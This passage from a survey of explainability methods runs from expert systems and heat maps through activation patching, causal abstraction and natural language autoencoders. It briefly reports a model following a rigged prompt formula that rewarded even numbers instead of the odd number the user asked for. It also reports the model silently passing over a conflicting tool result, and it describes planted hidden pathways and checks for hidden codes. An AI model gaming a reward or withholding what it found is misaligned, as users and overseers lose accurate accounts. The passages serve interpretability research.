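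These results do not quite show that the report drives the agent's ordinary behaviour. The researchers had to reset the memory as well as change the report for the intervention to work. An intact memory may be enough by itself to send the agent to the right room. If so, the report and the memory are like the lightning and the arsonist in the forest fire, since either could produce the outcome without the other. A similar doubt applies to the reasoning that language models write out before answering.

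The reports also covered only where the ducks were. An agent might truthfully report that the dax is in the red room without revealing why it wants the dax. Roy and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to goals and plans with suitable training data. In later work on language models, *Self-CTRL* (2026) scores a model's explanation by how well it helps a judge predict the model's behaviour.

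### Did the reported reason choose the action?

The designs differ most in how the reason they report relates to the computation that chose the action.

| Design | What it reports | Did this choose the action? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | The rules and goals it used | Yes | Experts must write the rules, which lack justifications |
| NEOMYCIN | Its diagnostic strategy | Yes, where it asks a question | All control must go into metarules |
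| XPLAIN | The medical reason for a step | Indirectly, by shaping the code | Someone must build a medical model and a program-writing system |
| Madumal and colleagues' model | How an action serves the agent's goals | No | Someone must draw the graph |
| CausalXRL | Influences between features of the game | No | Experts must choose the features |
| Reverse world model | A scene that would lead to another action | No | The agent needs a second model, which may fail in unfamiliar situations |
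| Causal self-talk | The agent's information about its surroundings | It can, but memory may be enough | Training needs labelled data and changes the agent |

An explanation with a "no" in the third column can still be useful. People who watched the StarCraft II agent predicted its actions better with the causal model's explanations than with none. But an engineer looking for a fault needs to be more careful, because a model built on the assumption that the agent is pursuing its goals may hide that fault.

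The clearest "yes" answers come from programs whose designers had already written down the reasoning. This limits what the programs can do, as DARPA noted when it contrasted them with the learned systems that replaced them. The limitation may not matter much for a decision as simple as the lender's, and a log of the tests would be easy to keep.

None of the designs in the table determines on its own when someone needs an explanation. Beyer and colleagues argue that a self-explainable system should ideally detect events that matter to its user and explain them without being asked. Some early attempts look for unusual behaviour and sort it by likely cause. This could help when the user doesn't know that anything has gone wrong, but a system that misidentifies the cause would give the user a false explanation they hadn't asked for.

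## Explaining a deep network by changing its inputs

Most deep networks don't record why they produced an output, but anyone who can run one can change its input and see whether the output changes. This is an intervention, so it can reveal causes. Researchers have done much of this work on image classifiers, for example by covering part of a photo with a grey square. Software can run similar experiments on a language model by editing its prompt.

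### Heat maps and local approximations

*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau et al., 2018) describes two ways to make a heat map of the parts of an image that matter to a classifier. The simpler way is to cover one part of the image at a time and record how the output changes. The other way, which requires access to the network's weights, is to calculate the gradient, which measures how much a very small change to each pixel would affect the output.

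A local approximation is a simple model that behaves like a complicated one on inputs close to a given input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used method for building one. LIME divides a photo into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, and records the network's output each time. It then fits a linear model, which gives each patch a weight and adds up the weights of the visible patches. Altered photos closer to the original count for more in the fit. LIME limits the linear model to a few patches so that a person can understand it.

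To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues built a bad classifier on purpose. They trained it on 20 photos, choosing wolves in snow and huskies without snow. It labelled an animal a wolf whenever the photo had snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labelled a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

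This is encouraging, but no comparison group looked at the photos twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. The flaw was also easy for people to see and name.

A linear model can misrepresent how causes combine. Suppose we fit one to the lender's program, using all eight combinations of the two tests and the guarantor and counting each combination equally. The guarantor gets a weight of 0.75, and each test gets 0.25. The applicant might conclude that passing the income test would get her a quarter of the way to a loan, when passing that test alone would not change the decision. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly nonlinear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the approximation fits and reporting the result to the user.

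### Checking that a heat map depends on the network

A heat map that highlights the bird in a photo may not explain how the network recognized it, since a drawing of the bird's outline would also look convincing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and made a new map each time. Replacing the weights destroys what the network learned, so a map that explains the network should change a great deal.

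Maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at one of the network's last layers. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, hardly changed. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without training. An engineer could not use such a map to find a fault in the network, because the map would look much the same whatever the network had learned.

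In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on data with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the answers. Some methods still produced maps that an analyst might have accepted, because the object's shape remained visible.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the weight test's results depend on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. The paper accepts the principle behind the test, so its objection is a reason to be careful about condemning a method outright, but it doesn't make a map that stays the same when the weights change any more useful.

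LIME has a milder version of the same problem. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeated the weight test on three networks and scored how similar the patterns of edges in the maps were before and after, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Grad-CAM scored about 0.07 on the two convolutional networks, whereas LIME scored about 0.86 on two of the three. LIME takes the outlines of its patches from the photo, so its maps look similar whatever the network does. Its ranking of the pixels changed much more, with a correlation of about 0.25. The useful information in a LIME map is therefore which patches it highlights, not how neatly they follow the object.

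*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient, because a map can depend on the network and still not help with the task at hand. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), which summarizes several years' work, reports that simple heat maps often increased people's trust in a network without helping them predict its output, and sometimes made their predictions worse.

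Even a good map explains only the network it came from. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained models based on six existing networks to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated images. Several models predicted the ratings well, but maps from different networks generally agreed only weakly. A researcher who had used only one of these models could easily have mistaken its map for a map of what people look at.

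### Finding a region that is enough for the label

*Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021) replaces the loose idea of importance with a definition. An explanation of a label is a set of pixels that is enough to produce the label when the rest of the image is masked, where no smaller part of the set is enough on its own. Each pixel is a variable in a causal model, either visible or masked, and the outcome is whether the label stays the same.

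Finding such a set exactly is impractical, since a photo of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 of these variables. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* presents the current version of the method, a tool called ReX, which finds an approximate answer as follows:

1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Mask every combination of rectangles and run the classifier on each altered image.
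3. Score each rectangle by a form of its degree of responsibility, which here is 1 divided by the number of rectangles in the smallest sufficient combination that includes it. If the classifier needs both left-hand rectangles to produce "bus", each scores one half.
4. Divide the rectangles that matter into four again and repeat. If two are needed together, keep one visible while dividing the other. Stop when the pieces have fewer than 10 pixels or all score the same.
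5. Share each piece's score among its pixels. Repeat the whole process from 20 random starting divisions and average the results, since an unlucky first cut could distort them.
6. Start with a fully masked image and restore pixels in order of their scores until the classifier produces the original label.

The pixels restored in the last step are the explanation. A few may be unnecessary, but together they are enough for the classifier to give the same label, which ReX has checked by running the classifier on them. LIME chooses its highlighted patches using a stand-in model, so they may not be enough.

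One example image shows a person standing in front of the middle of a bus. The map of scores is crude after a single starting division. More divisions produce a peak on either side of the person, and after 100 the higher peak is around the rear tyre. The rear tyre alone is enough for the network to label the image "bus", while the front tyre is enough only with a small piece of the rear one. Few people would have guessed this, and it might worry engineers who work on driver assistance.

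The researchers compared ReX with other methods by restoring pixels in the order each method ranked them until the original label returned. The table gives the average share of the image they had to restore, on photos from the standard ImageNet collection.

| Classifier | ReX | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 3.3% | 6.5% | 4.9% |
| ConvNext | 2.9% | 4.9% | 3.4% |
| ViT | 16.9% | 22.5% | 62.8% |

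The researchers also pasted black patches over parts of photos without changing the labels. A good explanation should avoid the patches. With ResNet50, about 97 per cent of the area of ReX's explanations lay outside them, compared with 85 to 92 per cent for the other methods. ReX took about 6 seconds per image, and Grad-CAM took about 4.

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* claims that ReX also does better on insertion scores, which measure how quickly the classifier's confidence rises as pixels return in ranked order. This is true for ResNet50, but LIME scored higher on ViT, with 0.73 against 0.69 on ImageNet. The size comparison also favours ReX somewhat, since it was built to find small sufficient regions.

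A sufficient region can reveal that a classifier reached the right label for the wrong reason. Chockler's talk slides, *Causes and Explanations in Practical Applications*, show a photo whose label, "cowboy hat", seemed correct until the sufficient region exposed a misclassification.

It is harder to say what the region shows about the original, unmasked photo. Most of the test images are nearly blank, and the classifier might treat them differently from ordinary photos. The choice of mask also matters. *3D ReX* (2025) calls it open to debate and mentions constant values, noise and blurring as options. Even a mask of zeros may not be black, because the software applies it after processing the image, as *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) notes.

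A photo can also contain several regions that are each enough for the label. ReX found four in a picture of a starfish, and *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) shows an image with three. Similarly, if an applicant passes both of the lender's tests and also has a guarantor, either would have got her the loan. If the lender told her only about the guarantor, she might think she would lose the loan without one. An explanation can avoid this problem by showing several regions, or by giving what *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) calls a complete explanation, a set of pixels that is enough for the label and whose removal from the original image changes the label.

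### The closest input that changes the output

The applicant may have little use for a list of facts that were enough for her refusal. She wants to know what would have reversed it. A counterfactual explanation gives the closest input that would have produced a different output. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this approach in 2017. In symbols, it means finding the altered input x′ that solves

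minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

where x is the actual input, f is the model, y′ is the output the person wanted, and d measures the distance between the two inputs. When the output is a number, software can instead minimise λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), and raise λ, the penalty for missing the target, until the output is close enough to y′.

The formula doesn't specify how to measure distance. The applicant could get the loan by adding a guarantor, or by earning 5,000 more and owing 5,000 less. If we count the inputs that change, adding a guarantor is the smaller change, because it alters one input instead of two. We could instead divide each change by how much that input typically varies between people and add up the results. If the typical spread is 20,000 for income and 10,000 for debt, the second option scores 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, which makes it the smaller change if adding a guarantor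 counts as 1.

| Change | Inputs changed | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|
| Add a guarantor | 1 | 1 |
| Raise income to 40,000 and cut debt to 15,000 | 2 | 5,000/20,000 + 5,000/10,000 = 0.75 |

Measuring distance by counting changes favours the guarantor, while scaling the changes favours changing her finances. Both answers are true of the same program, so which one she gets depends only on the distance measure chosen.

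Neither measure is obviously right. Counting treats a pay rise of 5,000 and one of 500,000 as the same distance. Scaling makes her explanation depend on other people. If debts typically varied by only 5,000, changing her finances would be a distance of 1.25, and adding a guarantor, at a distance of 1, would be the smaller change. Setting the guarantor's distance at 1 is also arbitrary. If one customer in ten has a guarantor, that input has a standard deviation of 0.3, and dividing by it would give a distance of 3.3.

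Typical spread also doesn't measure how hard an input is for the applicant to change. She may have a sister who would readily act as guarantor, or she may have nobody to ask. A lender that disliked dealing with guarantors could choose a scale that never ranked that option first, without saying anything false. Showing her both options would be better, and they are also the two causes that Halpern's 2015 definition identifies. A model with hundreds of inputs may have too many options to list, but the lender could still show her a few that differ from one another and let her choose.

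The closest change also barely meets the threshold for approval. If the applicant raises her income to exactly 40,000 as advised, and the lender then raises its minimum to 41,000, she will still be refused.

### Changes that cannot happen

The formula may also yield an impossible change. If the lender's program used age, the closest approved applicant might be identical to her but four years younger. A designer can prevent this by holding some inputs fixed or letting them change in only one direction.

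Excluding counterfactuals that require impossible changes is sensible when the purpose is advice, but it can hide what someone contesting a decision most needs to know. In McDonnell's example of hidden discrimination, nobody could act on "You would have been accepted if you belonged to another ethnic group", but it would be strong evidence for a complaint. A lender should therefore search for counterfactuals without restrictions when it audits its program, and remove the impossible ones only when it gives advice.

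A subtler problem is that changing one thing in life often changes another. Suppose the applicant can earn 5,000 more by taking a job in another city, but has to borrow 4,000 to move. Her debt rises to 24,000, and she has to repay 9,000 rather than 5,000. The formula leaves this out because it treats income and debt as independent. The program does too, so the explanation is faithful to the program but is poor advice for her. To give better advice, the lender would also need a causal model of her finances. It could then intervene on the job in that model, work out her new income and debt, and run the program on those.

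ReX also changes its inputs independently, but with better justification, because covering a cat's ear in a photo does not alter its eye. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* admits that this independence may seem far-fetched, since pixels showing the ear usually come with pixels showing the eye. The two sets of pixels are correlated because of the cat, and neither causes the other.

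Gilpin and colleagues note that changes too small for people to notice can switch a network's label for an image to any other. The closest image with a different label may therefore look identical to the original, so it satisfies the formula but explains nothing to a person. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* instead uses the regions that ReX finds to generate its altered scans.

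### Letting users fool the network

Images altered in this way are called adversarial examples. They inspired Hoffman and colleagues to propose that users learn a network's limits by fooling it. They reason that someone who asks why a network answered "wolf" and not "husky" can look for a change that turns one answer into the other. They also want users to see how the network performs at its boundary conditions, which a display of typical successes would not show. The user chooses which contrast to explore, so the designer does not have to guess it.

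For example, a user who suspects that the wolf classifier relies on fur colour could darken a husky's coat, and the label would stay the same. If she then pasted snow beneath the dog, the label would change to "wolf". She would then have a user self-explanation, which she could test by predicting the label for a wolf on dark grass.

The evidence for this kind of exploration is mostly indirect. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Groce and colleagues in which people examined many mistakes by a program that sorted online posts, in some cases into posts about atheism and posts about Christianity. They didn't notice a serious problem with the data, so seeing failures is clearly not always enough to reveal one. When Ribeiro and colleagues worked with these posts, a classifier relied on words such as "Posting" that had nothing to do with religion. It was right 94 per cent of the time on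 posts from the same collection but only 57 per cent on web pages from elsewhere.

But people in these studies could only look at mistakes, whereas Hoffman and colleagues want users to create some themselves. Before they saw any explanations, all 12 students who mentioned snow also suggested other patterns, and they had no way to find out which was right. Testing the network on one edited photo could have ruled out several of these patterns.

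*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* offers some support for showing people how a network responds when an image changes. The researchers built diagrams showing how the network's confidence varied with different combinations of visible regions. In their user studies, these diagrams helped people understand the network's decisions better than ordinary heat maps did, but the diagrams took longer to read. Software chose the combinations, so the studies do not show that users would choose useful ones themselves.

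Changing a network's inputs may not always help a person understand it. An adversarial example made of invisible noise gives her nothing to learn from, so the inputs have to differ in ways she can see. She might also look for a pattern in errors that have none, as participants seem to have done in one of the experiments Lombrozo describes.

She is also likely to stop too early. Once she finds that snow makes the classifier label a husky as a wolf, she may feel that she understands the classifier and test only more photos with snow. She would learn more from photos that could disprove her rule, such as one of a husky on pale sand. The classifier would probably label that husky a wolf too, because it responds to any light background at the bottom of the picture.

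## Finding causes inside a deep network

Editing a photo or a prompt shows which parts of an input matter, but not what the network does with them. Researchers with access to the network's weights can learn more by changing its activations.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in layers. Each layer computes an activation for every token, using the previous layer's activations for that token and earlier tokens, so the activations form a grid with one position for each token at each layer. The last token's activation in the final layer determines what the model writes next.

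### Activation patching

Suppose a model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Activation patching looks for the places inside the model where the difference between the two cities matters, by copying activations from one run into the other. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, use these two prompts to illustrate the method before training models to predict its results. It works as follows:

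1. Run the model on "Rome is the capital of", the source prompt, and save its activations.
2. Run it on "Paris is the capital of", the destination prompt, and note the score it gives "Italy". The score is a raw number that the model computes for every possible next token.
3. Run the destination prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one from the source run. Let the model compute everything after that as usual.
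4. See how far the score for "Italy" has moved.
5. Repeat for other layers and tokens.

To compare results across prompts, researchers divide the change by the largest change they would expect:

effect = (patched score − destination score) / (source score − destination score)

If "Italy" scores 2 in the ordinary Paris run, 10 in the Rome run and 6 in the patched run, the effect is (6 − 2) / (10 − 2), or 0.5, so the patch has moved the model halfway from one prompt's behaviour to the other's. An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it did as much as changing the whole prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the effect can exceed 1 when a patch overshoots, or fall below 0 when it pushes the model the wrong way.

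Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend measuring the difference between the two answers' scores, here "Italy" minus "France". They found that measuring the probability of the right answer instead could miss components that work against that answer.

The places where a patch works form a path through the grid. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports experiments in which a model was given sentences such as "the linguist will see the student" and later had to name the linguist. Patching worked at the word for the person in early layers and at the last token in late ones. In the capitals example, the model would first hold the information about Rome at the word "Rome" and later move it to "of", where it makes the prediction.

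The choice of source prompt also determines which difference in behavior patching can explain. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, discuss the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version locates those that deal with language. Neither would find a component that does the same thing in both runs. So patching between prompts about Paris and Rome can help explain why the model answered "Italy" and not "France", but not why it named a country at all.

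### What a patch can miss

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether the activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the activation is necessary for the behaviour. The two methods can give different results. Suppose, for example, that a small network has learned the lending rule and has one activation for the result of each of the rule's tests.

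| Run before the patch | Patch | Decision afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fails both tests, no guarantor: refuse | Income test changed to "pass" | Refuse |
| Passes both tests, no guarantor: approve | Income test changed to "fail" | Refuse |
| Passes both tests, has a guarantor: approve | Income test changed to "fail" | Approve |

Only the second patch shows that the network uses the income test. Someone who tried only the first or third might conclude that it doesn't.

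Large language models have similar redundancy. Some contain backup components that do little until a researcher disables the main one, and then perform its function, just as Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy's had not. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the main component's contribution, so the main component looked less than a third as important as it was.

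A successful patch can also mislead. In an invented example from the same paper, a network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One component copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Patching that neuron alone restores "Prize", because its saved value already reflects the earlier steps. A researcher who stopped there would miss the component that copied "Nobel".

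The result also depends on how researchers create the second run. In an influential 2022 study, Meng and colleagues added random noise to the name of a landmark or person and concluded that certain early-to-middle layers recall facts. Zhang and Nanda repeated the test on GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The peak effect in those layers was two to five times as high when they added noise as when they swapped in a similar name, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. They suspect that noise puts the network into states it doesn't normally enter, so they recommend swapping names.

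Even interventions that add no noise often push activations outside their natural range, according to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). This shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it is a problem if it triggers a process that produces the expected answer and plays no part in the network's ordinary behaviour.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could tell when this had happened. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways did nothing on the test prompts, but some interventions set them off. An obvious check is to measure how far the altered activation lies from ordinary ones. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two such measures did worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46. (AUROC is a score for telling two classes apart, where 0.5 is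 chance and 1 is perfect.)

Liu and Chen's own check holds later neurons within the range they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A more elaborate version made up some of this drop, but not on every task.

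In unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent on one grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen deliberately kept the search from using the directions that carried the real signal. Ordinary patching is probably much safer than this restricted search, though the check could have missed unusual combinations of neuron activity.

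Researchers can reduce these risks by combining several tests. *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests that evidence for a mechanism is strong when patching it restores the behaviour, removing it destroys the behaviour, a simpler replacement preserves the behaviour, and the results hold on new examples. Patching unrelated activations is a useful comparison, since it should have little effect.

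### Causal abstraction

Patching shows that an activation matters, but not what the network computes with it. Researchers who use causal abstraction make a larger claim, that a simple causal model describes how the network works. The claim holds if intervening on the causal model has the same effect as intervening on the matching parts of the network.

Suppose an engineer trains a network on the lender's past decisions and suspects that it has learned the lending rule. She picks some neurons that she thinks hold the result of the income test. She runs the network on an applicant who fails only that test and has no guarantor, but replaces those neurons' values with the ones from a run on an applicant who passes it. In the causal model, changing the income test to "pass" gets the first applicant the loan, so the network should now approve the loan too. For an applicant who fails both tests,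 the same swap should change nothing. The engineer tries many pairs of applicants and calculates how often the network and the model agree, a share that researchers call the interchange intervention accuracy.

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers use an alignment map to convert an activation into new coordinates. They swap values in those coordinates and then convert the result back. Most studies use linear maps, which can only rotate and stretch the activation.

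*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed why this restriction matters. It proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations, so a complicated enough map can compute the algorithm's variables from the activations even if the network never computed them.

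They also showed this in practice. One task was to finish sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Their maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The maps also matched the algorithm to small trained models that couldn't do the task.

Sutter and colleagues also cite earlier work by Méloux and others showing that several algorithms can match the same network, so a match does not prove that the network uses a particular one. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare the problem to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard statistical methods found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Similarly, many methods for interpreting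 AI, including some causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of random networks.

Linear maps avoid Sutter and colleagues' result, but they assume that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that networks sometimes don't. A sensible precaution is to repeat the analysis with a rival causal model and on a network with random weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did with heat maps. If the engineer's network matches the lending rule no better than an untrained one does, she has learned nothing about how her network makes decisions. The complexity of the map is also informative. As training went on in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, which suggests that training had brought the networks closer to the algorithm.

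### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Causal abstraction starts with a guess about what the network computes. Other methods try to discover the network's variables. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but many seem to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate such mixtures. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Training rewards it for rebuilding the activation accurately while using few features. One published set for the model Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 features for each layer, 32 times the number of values in the activation. Researchers or language models label each feature by reading the passages in which it is most active.

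An attribution graph estimates how these features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) compares graphs before and after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. Features most active in passages about the Louvre or a Paris cemetery disappeared from the graph after the edit. The features that appeared included one most active in a passage about rival popes in Rome and Avignon.

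The arrows in these graphs are estimates, so researchers still need to confirm them by changing the features. The dictionary of features can also be incomplete, and a graph cannot show the influence of anything missing from it.

### Activation oracles

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, so researchers can insert an activation in place of a token and ask the model what the activation means. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* reports that this is unreliable because the answers can sound sensible but be entirely made up. Adding a small adapter, trained on activations with known descriptions, made the answers more reliable. The method could often recover an unstated fact that the model had worked out on the way to an answer. For example, if someone asked for the capital of the country where the Colosseum stands, that fact would be "Italy".

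An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train it on activations from conversations where they already know the answer, often because an instruction in the conversation determines it. Karvonen and colleagues, who named these models, found that they perform better when first trained on a more general task, such as reproducing the text that came just before the activation.

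In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained oracles of their own at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Rewording a question changed the scores by about 10 per cent. When they asked one oracle about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, its answer included a made-up reason about memorable brand names. They trained the oracles on a single narrow set of questions, so better oracles may do this less. But any question contains a hint about the answer. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle's answer may come from the question instead of the activation.

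### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published their main method, the natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. If it succeeds, the text must contain much of the information in the activation.

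Both start as copies of the model under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is the verbaliser's text and R(z) is the reconstructor's reconstruction of h from that text. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that led to smaller reconstruction errors.

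The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. Untrained copies produced nonsense when given an activation, so the researchers began with a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, describe what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. An added penalty during reinforcement learning helped keep the text readable.

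The researchers measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 1.0 and the reconstructor's error was 0.3, it would have explained 0.7 of the variance. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

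The descriptions also became more informative, though on one classification task accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83 to 86 per cent. To check whether the verbaliser's text contained a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased it, shuffled its points and translated it into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

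The warm start may make the verbaliser's text convincing to readers for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. It taught the verbaliser to write imagined accounts like those generated by another model, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduced unknown biases. Later training rewards the verbaliser for information that helps rebuild the activation, but the style of the imagined accounts remains.

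### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

To test whether the descriptions capture something that affects behaviour, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The verbaliser's text for the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had chosen its rhyme before starting that line.

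The researchers edited that text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned each version into an activation. The researchers subtracted the original's activation from the edited version's to get a direction from rabbit to mouse, then added this direction to the model's activation at the line break. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

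This steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended with a mouse "in a house of a cat". In a stricter test, the researchers replaced the activation with the edited version instead of adding a push to it, and Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. So the idea seems sound, but the layer they used in Opus may not have been the one that mattered most.

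The push might only have made the word "mouse" more likely, without changing any plan. A second experiment addresses this. A user asked for an odd number, but the prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the verbaliser's text to describe even numbers as penalised, and used the difference to push the activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random push. The edit didn't mention any particular number, so it can't have worked just by promoting a word. But the model's tendency to give even numbers was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

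### False details

The verbaliser's text often contains false details. Its text for the rhyming couplet referred to an introductory line that was not in the prompt, and its text for a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not include. The researchers found that general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred over several tokens. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level throughout training.

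These checks work only for claims about the text the model was reading, because a person can compare those claims with the original. Researchers most want to trust claims about what the model was thinking, but they have nothing similar to compare those with.

The descriptions are still useful as leads. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or other languages. The verbaliser's text mentioned Russian well before the model replied, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and they found examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

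In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492, but Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The verbaliser's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand. An attribution graph supported this, showing that the earlier answer influenced the response more than the tool's result did.

### Why information may not be a cause

*PatchLens* (2026) distinguishes tools that read a network's internal state from those that intervene on it. A verbaliser is a reading tool. Training rewards it for mentioning any information that helps to rebuild the activation, whether or not later layers use that information. It can therefore reveal information that doesn't affect behaviour, as can the decoders that Roy and colleagues discuss.

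Suppose a language model refuses a loan application that lists the applicant's home town. The model's activations probably contain the town, and a verbaliser might well mention it, but this does not show that the model discriminated against people from that town. To find out, an engineer could patch in the activation from an otherwise identical application with a different town. If the refusal stands after she has tried the relevant layers and tokens, and changing the town on the form makes no difference either, the town probably did not cause the refusal.

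A model can also fail to use information that would give it the right answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions in a test by Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025, *Circuits Updates*). When the researchers added a statement that the user intended harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. They traced the drop to a feature associated with refusal, which reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing the feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent. The model evidently still had the information it needed but was not using it to choose its answer.

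Information inside a network affects its behaviour only if later parts of the network respond to it. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing it will steer the model's behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells*, which studies why models sometimes use a word after being told to avoid it, treats readings from the layers as correlations and then tests them by patching. Descriptions in words should also be treated as correlations and tested in this way.

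### Where the field stood in late 2026

Researchers disagree about how fully they will be able to explain a large network. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding how networks work. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but was making better progress at turning activations into text. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for its working models, but does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

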